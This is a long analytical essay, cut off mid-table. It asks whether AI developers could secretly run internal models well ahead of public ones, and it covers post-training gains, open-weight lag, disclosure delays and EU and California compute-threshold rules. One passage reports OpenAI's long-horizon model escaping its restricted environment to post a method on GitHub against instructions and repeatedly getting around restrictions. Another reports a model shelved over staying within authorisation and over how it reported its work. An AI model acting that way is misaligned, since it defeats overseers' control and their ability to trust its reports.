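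Each condition has its own return, similar to $r$, that must be above 1 for the condition to hold. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

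Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. If part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, the rate on a fixed stock of chips would be lower than these estimates. The model also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, either of which could prevent an explosion in some of the 49% of simulations that produced one.

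## Why these gains could stay hidden, and what works against secrecy

If a developer spent a few months greatly improving its best model using chips it already had, people outside the company might not notice. Further training leaves few visible traces, and companies have several reasons to keep quiet about it. But they also have strong reasons to release what they build, and their methods tend to spread.

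### What outsiders would see

A new pretraining run is hard to hide completely. It takes months of chip time, and many people have to prepare the data, choose the design and keep the machines running. The developer usually announces the resulting model under a new name, if only to earn back the cost.

A warm-started change needs no new data centre, and a small team may be enough because the base model and training software already exist. Finding the change can take many experiments, but AI companies run experiments all the time, so the extra ones wouldn't stand out.

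The Chinese developer Z.ai reported large gains made this way between GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and GLM-5.3, released in August. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai kept the same base model and expanded post-training, with more practice tasks and more computing power. By the company's own figures, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit security flaws. Z.ai says the cybersecurity skills improved faster than it had expected.

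Z.ai announced the upgrade and gave it a new version number, but it could have kept the new weights for its own staff. Outsiders would have continued testing GLM-5.2 and assumed it was Z.ai's best model.

Developers sometimes release an update without changing the model's name. Epoch AI lists three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from April, June and September 2025. The September version scored about 143 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the June version about 140, although the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the difference could be chance. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that much of the progress now comes after a model ships, through more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or thinking time. Outsiders can retest a released product if they have access to it, but not a checkpoint that never leaves the company.

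### Why a company might keep quiet

The most obvious motive for secrecy is competition. AI Frontiers points out that a company whose AI speeds up its own research has little reason to sell rivals the same help. In 2025, Google already had an internal coding assistant that was trained on its private data and that outsiders couldn't buy.

Releasing a model also lets rivals train on its outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. A leading company could prevent most of this by keeping its strongest model to itself or offering it only to selected customers.

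A fixed stock of chips gives a company another reason to keep its best models internal, because customers and research compete for the same chips. The forum essay on secret intelligence explosions predicts that a company with automated researchers would use its best models for research and sell weaker ones. To outsiders, the company might even seem to be slowing down.

The risk of theft is another reason for a company to keep quiet about a model's abilities, since thieves then have less reason to try to steal it. Training a leading model costs close to $1 billion, and export controls are meant to keep the necessary chips away from America's adversaries, so a hostile state might prefer to steal a finished model. AI Frontiers notes that a thief who waits for the public release is already months behind, which makes internal models the better target. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal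 messages and took information about how its researchers design models. A stolen checkpoint would be worse, because the thief would get every improvement the company had trained into it without needing to understand any of them.

The essay also lists political motives. A company may fear that the public will panic about lost jobs or catastrophic risks, and that the government will then slow it down, shut it down or take it over. The government might prefer secrecy too if it saw the technology as a military advantage. A company that revealed rapid progress could also provoke its rivals into racing harder. According to the essay, secrecy would become easier once AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would need to be involved.

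These arguments are mostly about what a company would have reason to do, and they don't show that any company has done it. Some of the motives are also reasons to hold a model back, but not to hide it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, people at both companies have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, because many employees think the models are too powerful to release safely. A company can hold back a model and still tell the public what it can do. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model about a month after it began using the model internally, but held back the model.

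### Why secrecy is costly

The main obstacle to secrecy is money. The essay's author guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, in the middle of a range from $70 million to $2 trillion. Investors care about users and revenue, and a secret product has neither. Private investors have funded projects of that size, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas development in Australia, but those investors knew what they were funding.

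Using existing chips reduces the need for new investment, so a secret effort is easier to finance than the essay assumes. The company would still have to pay for electricity, salaries and the chips themselves, and it would lose the revenue from every chip it moved from serving customers to research. Sales of older models could cover these costs only as long as customers preferred them to rivals' newest models, which might not be long in a close race.

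Secrecy also makes hiring harder, because people like to work on products that others have heard of, though this would matter less if AI systems did most of the work. Companies also learn from customers where their models fail, and may need customers' interactions with those models to train better ones. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that releasing models before they help build their successors would also help developers improve alignment, meaning how reliably models do what people intend.

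Employees can also make secrecy harder. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, draws on more than two dozen sources. So many people talking about unreleased models is good evidence that these companies can't keep the existence of a major advance quiet for long, but weaker evidence that outsiders would learn the details or believe them. In the forum essay, the author worries that the public would dismiss an employee's warning as more hype. A commenter replied that documents or records of the model at work could be convincing, and the author became somewhat more hopeful that employees could make a credible case.

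Another commenter doubted the whole scenario. They expected progress to speed up gradually and thought competition would reduce the value of a small lead, since cheap models can already do much of what expensive ones do. They saw the record so far as evidence against secrecy. They added that governments might be able to police the companies if only one or two were capable of an intelligence explosion.

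The essay's author answered that progress can be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and its internal progress speeds up from one point a month to three. Its employees see steady progress at the new pace, but the public sees nothing for six months and then a jump of 18 points instead of the usual six. This depends on the release schedule, and a company under pressure from competitors may well release more often as progress speeds up.

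### How much insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders tried to quantify the advantage of working inside a leading AI company. They imagined a crystal ball that shows a well-connected outside researcher everything that researcher will know at some future date, and asked how many months ahead it would have to look to be as useful as a job at the company. Their median guess was 2.5 months, about the same as the median answer from the company staff they asked.

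The figure is low partly because they think companies have little "secret sauce". Models with openly available weights are not far behind, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. Insiders also learn mainly about their own employer, so they can be as surprised as anyone else by what other companies release. For example, DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most people at American AI companies had expected.

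Competition has also shortened the time between training a model and releasing it. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Buck and Anders doubt that it could stay competitive today if it held back a leading model that long.

They list only three exceptions. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the best balance between model size and training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI staff also knew long before others how to train models to reason, and how much they could gain from reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. The last two exceptions concern post-training, so warm-started methods may be more likely to stay private than the low average suggests.

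The 2.5-month figure is a guess about information that helps with safety research, made by people who hear a lot of industry gossip. A member of the public or a legislator without those contacts would be further behind. Buck and Anders expect the gap to shrink in the near term, but to grow if one company's AI speeds up research so much that the company no longer fears being overtaken.

### How a private method gets out

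OpenAI's reasoning models are the clearest dated example. The project, then called Q*, existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released the first model based on it, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an article from the end of that month on how R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

OpenAI therefore had the method to itself for at least ten months, then lost most of its lead in about four months. This history partly supports both sides of the argument. No competitor released a similar model while OpenAI kept quiet, although rumours were circulating and, according to Buck and Anders, OpenAI wrongly assumed that other companies already knew the method. Once o1 was public, others caught up quickly. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* notes that DeepSeek released a reasoning model before many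 American companies did.

The release itself seems to have made much of the difference. When one company shows that something is possible, others know it is worth trying, even if they don't know exactly how it was done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile and also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with little public information.

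Methods also spread when researchers gossip or change jobs, even if a company never releases the model that uses them. But rivals can't train on the outputs of an unreleased model, and if the company never mentions it, they may not know there is anything to reproduce.

Epoch AI argues that even a company that knew exactly how to reproduce a rival's advance would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader moved further ahead. Methods that start from an existing model, such as the reinforcement learning behind R1, largely remove that wait. The speed that lets a developer apply such a change unnoticed also lets a rival copy it quickly, if the rival has a good enough base model.

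Open weights help spread those base models. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats a claim from people in China's AI industry that DeepSeek supplies a base model that nearly matches the leading ones, and that other companies close the remaining gap with post-training. This is hearsay, but it fits how little chip time post-training can take.

Knowing the method may still not be enough to keep up. Leading American companies have around ten times as much compute as many of their Chinese and open-model competitors. Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) can fully make up for that, though it guesses that distillation narrows the gap severalfold. The leaders can also use ideas that open developers publish.

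### How far behind open-weight models are

If methods spread quickly, open-weight models, which anyone can download, should stay close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured the gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date when the leading model of the time was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

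That definition of catching up is lenient, because the open model only has to beat the older leader in at least 5% of simulated versions of the data. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the leader's, the average delay grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

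For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with an index score of 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. By these best estimates, Kimi K2.6 was between five and eight months behind.

The gap looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry estimates in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind.

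| Measure | Models or period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter definition |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | earlier open-weight models | 6 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows don't show that open models fell further behind over the summer, because the tests differ and closed models were improving too. But if Z.ai's account is right, GLM-5.3 reached its place through post-training alone, so warm-started changes can help followers keep up as well as help leaders extend their lead.

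Vals, a company that evaluates AI, tested how well models could break into simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report, says that a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, available only to approved users, achieved about 81% of the goals and an open DeepSeek model 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model 21. So restricting access to a model doesn't guarantee a large lead over what anyone can download, at least on this kind of task.

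The general figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from outside services that run the open models badly. Epoch AI also suspects that open developers tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks.

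Open and closed models have both improved since May, so the current delay could be shorter or longer than four months. Moonshot has released Kimi K3, which in Interconnects' view is clearly the strongest open model so far and owes little to copying American models' outputs. Among closed models, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November, about 15 points above GPT-5.5.

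New measurements of this kind wouldn't reveal what companies keep to themselves, because they include only models with public test results. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, reads a METR chart as showing that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on an index called AECI between February and September 2026.

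Secrecy could make the measured gap between closed and open models shrink while the real gap grows. Suppose the best closed model scores 160, the best open one scores 152, and both improve by one point a month. Then the closed company stops releasing models, and its internal progress doubles to two points a month. Six months later the open model scores 158, so the public gap has fallen from 8 points to 2. But the company's internal model has reached 172, so the real gap is 14. Other closed companies would probably still be releasing models, so one company's secrecy would distort the measured gap less than in this example.

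## How far internal models have run ahead of public ones

Outsiders cannot directly measure the gap between an AI company's best internal model and its best public one, but in several cases they later learned roughly what a company had and when. The table shows how long it took the public to find out about a model separately from how long it took before they could use it, since the two delays can be very different.

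| Model | In internal use or testing | Outsiders learned of it | Public could use it | Built on an earlier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | pretraining finished around August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | no, new base model |
| o1 | project existed by November 2023 | September 2024, after rumours | September 2024 | yes, according to outside analysts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | by March 2026 | about a month after internal use began | restricted release only | unclear |
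| OpenAI's long-horizon model | by May 2026 | May 2026 | not by 20 July 2026 | unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | by August 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 | unclear |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | by 1 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | not by 29 November 2026 | unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | by September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | never | unclear |

The dates for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck and Anders, and most of the others come from the companies' own announcements.

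The starting dates mark different stages of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research stage, in which the company trains and tests a model in a sealed-off environment, and a later stage in which employees use it for practical work. GPT-4's seven months are counted from the end of pretraining, when OpenAI had only a base model, so its staff had the finished model for less than seven months. The date for o1 marks the existence of a project, which may have been well short of a finished model.

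Cancelling a model's release doesn't necessarily leave the public far behind a developer's internal models. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was unhappy with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its work to users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If that model is at least as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra, the public got that level of capability 50 days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation.

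Outsiders can also learn about a model's abilities before they learn about its problems. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that its long-horizon model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal use of the model because it kept getting around restrictions. By then, limited access had been back for several weeks.

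OpenAI had told the model to report its work on the NanoGPT speedrun only on the company's internal Slack. Instead, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted one of its discoveries, a better training method, on GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries.

### Claude Mythos Preview

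Because Anthropic published its test results early, outside researchers soon had some idea of what Mythos Preview could do. But most of them couldn't check the results themselves because access was restricted.

An independent measurement took longer to appear. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart on 8 May, between five and ten weeks later. The chart shows the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, and it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. So even after the delay, outsiders had only a lower limit for an early version, which Anthropic could have trained further in the meantime.

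Anthropic has since released other strong models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and the public may now have a model as capable as Mythos Preview without ever having had access to Mythos Preview itself. How far the public lags depends more on when people can use an equally capable model than on when they can use a particular one. Finding that date requires comparable test results for both models, which outsiders often don't have.

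### Results before the model

OpenAI revealed its mathematics model by publishing what the model had solved. On 1 September 2026, the company heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a $1 million prize. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying that the rumours and a "step change in performance" of its internal model led it to try the model on all the open Millennium Prize problems.

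The model's agents reached an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September, 88 hours after the first one started. The problem is whether smooth fluid motion can break down under the standard equations, and their proof shows that it can. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented both versions on 8 September.

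OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only five days earlier. In a post quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, it described the internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI therefore already had a more capable model internally when many customers were first trying its newest flagship.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, or about 11 for each group of results, though a group may cover more than one problem. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model responsibly. On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the model as not public,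 almost three months after OpenAI set it to work on the prize problems.

Published proofs are unusually good evidence about a hidden model, because mathematicians can check them without using it. But checking takes time. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae, and OpenAI withdrew three papers within days after experts found a significant error. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes didn't match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem.

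Even a correct proof doesn't show how much help the model had. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. The manuscripts also show little about how well the model writes software or does AI research, which matter more for forecasts of rapid progress.

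OpenAI had already published results from unreleased models several times. AI Frontiers noted in August 2025 that the public would have to wait months for the OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level at a leading maths competition. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results from an internal version of Astra, about a month before OpenAI released the model.

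Outsiders can't always tell which unreleased model produced a result. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* attributes it only to "one of its unreleased models", which could be the model behind the manuscripts or another one. Five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied with the proof. They published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written version, which they don't claim to understand fully.

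### Why the same delay can hide more

Measured in index points, the progress that a delay hides is

$$\text{hidden progress} = \text{pace} \times \text{lag}.$$

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by roughly 15 points a year. At that pace, a four-month lag before release would put public models 5 points behind internal ones. If internal progress were three times as fast, the same lag would put them 15 points behind, nearly as much as the 17-point gap between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

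The table applies the formula to several of the delays described above, with results in index points.

| Lag | 15 points a year | 30 points a year | 45 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (Mythos Preview's test results) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 months | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 7 months (GPT-4) | 9 | 18 | 26 |
| 10 months (o1) | 13 | 25 | 38 |

Brinton's five-point gap between Anthropic's internal and public models would mean a four-month lag at the slowest of these rates, if points on the index he used are about the same size as Epoch's.

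A steady lag need not mislead people who know about it. If progress continues at 15 points a year, an outsider can add five points to the best public score and be about right. But if the company's internal progress triples in speed without outsiders noticing, an outsider who still adds five points will underestimate the hidden model by ten. Warm-started improvements could cause this error, because they can speed up progress inside a company without changing when it releases its models.

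Progress can also speed up during the delay. Suppose the pace starts at 15 points a year and doubles every two months. After four months, the internal model has gained about 11 points, more than twice as much as it would have at a steady pace.

Epoch AI's scores suggest that public models may already be improving faster. They gained about 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and about 26 points a year from GPT-5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. If public models were four months behind internal ones, the gap would be about 4 points at the earlier rate and 9 at the later one. These figures may overstate the change in pace, because each rate depends on only two models and the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5, for example, is 155 to 166.

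Buck and Anders worry that during very rapid progress, a two-month delay could make much of an outside safety researcher's work irrelevant by the time it was finished. The public might also give its views only after companies had made decisions they couldn't reverse.

### What the known cases leave out

The table includes only cases that became public, so it can't show how many models are still secret or how capable they are. A leak described in AI Frontiers hints at how much outsiders normally miss. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models at Elon Musk's company xAI. Many of them may have been minor variants or failed experiments, but outsiders had no list of them before the leak.

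Recent cases also make delays look shorter than they are. A model that a company began using in September 2026 can appear in a list compiled in December only if the public learned of it within about three months. Suppose companies start using two new models every month, and the public learns of one after a month and the other after a year. After six months, outsiders know of six models, each with a delay of one month, and don't know of the other six. The true average delay is six and a half months.

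Older models are a better guide to these delays, because there has been more time for information about them to come out. The public learned of GPT-4 after seven months and o1 after ten, but learned of most of the 2026 models within weeks or a few months. Competition may have shortened the delays, as Buck and Anders believe, but the same pattern would appear if the public didn't yet know about the 2026 models with the longest delays.

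How much outsiders learn also depends on a company's reasons for disclosure. OpenAI began its work on the Millennium problems after hearing that others might have solved two of them, and a week later it had a famous result to announce. A company has less reason to publicise a model that is mainly useful for speeding up its own research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI as calling GPT-6.2 Astra its "first externally released model" to reach the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement. The wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier, but it isn't evidence that one did.

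Still, the evidence is against the most extreme suspicions. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed most of the 2026 cases themselves, including some that embarrassed them. If companies had regularly kept models far ahead of their public ones for years, former employees or later announcements would probably have revealed more examples from 2022 to 2024 by now. Delays of several months are well documented, but there is much less evidence for delays of a year or more, though they are possible.

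### A warm start or a new base?

Outsiders can learn much less from these cases about how companies made the gains. DeepSeek and Z.ai have stated which of their releases kept an existing base, but outsiders rarely have such a clear statement about a leading closed model. GPT-4 had a known pretraining run, but the claim that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base for o1 comes from SemiAnalysis.

The long-horizon model is a rare public example of an internal model changing after staff had started using it. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them better before restoring access. The public learned of this warm-started improvement only afterwards. The episode doesn't show whether the model's mathematical ability came from the same kind of training or from a new base model.

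Release dates can help narrow down how a new version was built. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused training of its most capable systems for part of that time. That left too little time for a typical pretraining run, so OpenAI either built the new version on existing weights or had started pretraining a new base before it shelved the old version.

Later in September, OpenAI said its internal mathematics model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. A month is short for pretraining, so post-training is a plausible source of the gain. The timing also fits a large reinforcement-learning run that OpenAI had put on hold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*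 reported in August. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August, four days before it set the model to work on the prize problems.

Matching dates are only circumstantial evidence that the model came from that run. Even if it did, reinforcement learning starts from an existing checkpoint, and OpenAI could have finished pretraining that checkpoint shortly before. To separate the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning, outsiders would need to know which checkpoint OpenAI used and how well it performed before the run.

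## What outsiders can detect and what developers must disclose

Outsiders who don't know which checkpoint a company started from have to judge its progress by other evidence, much of which concerns buildings, chips and released products. A warm-started improvement may leave all of these unchanged. Laws can require developers to report what outsiders can't observe, but coverage under the main laws depends on a model's training compute, which such an improvement hardly changes.

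### Buildings, power and chips

Satellite images and electricity data show roughly how much computing a company could do, but not what it uses its chips for. Chips draw a lot of power whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, so moving a cluster from one job to the other for two days would hardly show in a monthly electricity figure.

Chip purchases put a ceiling on how much training a company can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that developers can use to estimate the training compute of their own models, and outsiders can use it too:

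$$C = N \times L \times H \times U.$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is the length of the run in seconds, $H$ is each chip's peak speed, and $U$ is the share of that speed the chips reach. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that peak. In 100 days it can do about $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Outsiders can then rule out a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ operations in that time, because it would take about 290 days.

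Outsiders can't rule out much smaller runs. A two-day run on the same chips uses about $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which could easily go unnoticed among the company's other work. Even with exact figures for that run, outsiders would learn little about the result, because the formula gives the same answer whether the new method worked very well or failed.

### Products, leaks and company reports

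Once an improved model is on sale, outsiders can detect the gain from benchmark scores, even if the developer doesn't announce the update. But they can't tell from the scores whether the developer further trained an existing model or built a new base model.

Independent evaluators with early access can learn about an improvement before the public does. But they usually test whichever version the company gives them, and the company can keep training the model after that. If the company makes one change a week and an evaluation takes four weeks from first test to publication, the published results will be four changes out of date.

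Price and speed give clues about how a developer made a new version, since both depend partly on the model's size and architecture. If a much better version has the same price and speed as the old one, the developer may have trained the old model further, but it could also have pretrained a new model of similar size or accepted a lower profit. Price and speed are better clues to changes that save computation, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, which came with a large price cut but little change in ability.

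Leaks can reveal that a model exists, but employees have a harder time proving how capable it is. California's SB 53, an AI safety law from 2025, protects some employees who report dangers. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), it covers reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. These rules would give little help to an employee who simply thinks the public should know how far ahead an internal model is.

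Developers' own reports can be the most informative source, but companies choose much of what goes into them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 organisations disclose about the effects of their models. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are. It also found that under recent laws and voluntary commitments, developers increasingly share information privately. The review covers models after release, so it offers even less information about internal models.

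### How compute thresholds work

Under a compute threshold, developers have extra duties for models trained with more than a set number of operations. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, when they can't yet test the model's abilities. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for ability, but considers it the most suitable basis for a threshold for now.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large runs in advance, the notification can be due before training starts. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it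 from theft. It can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mainly postpone rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and don't include a new threshold for general-purpose models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, reported that reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for the year.

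Setting the threshold at a different number would not solve the problem of warm-started gains. A model far above or far below the threshold stays on the same side after a little more training, even if that training improves it a lot.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without relying on compute, including after an alert from its scientific panel, but someone must first know about the model's abilities. According to LexisNexis, the Commission gave lower priority in 2026 to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

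### Which compute counts

The EU's compute total covers more than pretraining. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including fine-tuning and generating private training data. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Self-training therefore adds much more to the total than the final fine-tuning alone.

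But the guidelines let developers leave out exploratory research, failed experiments, evaluations and the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. These exclusions make sense for measuring one model, but outsiders can learn little from the total about how much research a company is doing.

Developers can also leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. Suppose a developer trains a student on the answers of a teacher that took $10^{26}$ operations to train. If generating the answers and training the student together take $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the student is below the EU threshold, even if it has much of the teacher's ability. The Commission could still designate the student, but the compute count wouldn't flag it.

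### The one-third rule

Under a separate EU rule, as the Commission reads it, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that compute, and the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

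The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. The guidelines treat all the developer's later work on a model, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that under the guidelines the developer's further training never creates a new model.

The developer therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission of a warm-started improvement as if it were a new model. But it also can't escape its existing duties by claiming that the improved version is a separate research project. It has to keep its technical documentation up to date and keep assessing the model's risks, however little compute the improvement took.

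The rules are less clear for models that stay inside the company. The Act's definition leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A new base model used only by the company's researchers could therefore fall outside the rules, while an internal checkpoint descended from a released model seems to be covered. Some internal uses count as placing a model on the market, such as work essential to a service for customers. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

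### What California requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a company can't stay below the threshold by calling some of its training post-training. But later training counts toward the threshold by the number of operations it uses, not by how much it improves the model.

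Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, and CalMatters notes that the law exempts them from public-records requests.

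The duty concerns catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes these as risks that a model will contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, or evade its developer's control. If further training made a model much better at AI research, the company would have to report this only if the improvement was part of an assessment of one of those risks.

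Quarterly summaries are also slow compared with improvements that take days. If a company begins using a better model at a random point in the cycle, its next summary is due about six weeks later on average. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, say that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. With a gap that long, a quarterly summary could easily reach the state after the public announcement.

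### A large gain for 2% more compute

Suppose a developer trained its released model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. It then finds a better method and trains the model for another $10^{24}$ operations, or 2% more. On some important tests, the new version does as well as if it had originally been trained with five times as much compute. That gain is at the low end of the headline range in Epoch AI's 2023 study.

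Effective compute, as measured by those tests, has risen to $2.5 \times 10^{26}$, but the legal total only to $5.1 \times 10^{25}$. The table shows what this change and three variations of it would trigger.

| Starting compute and who makes the change | Under the EU's rules | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
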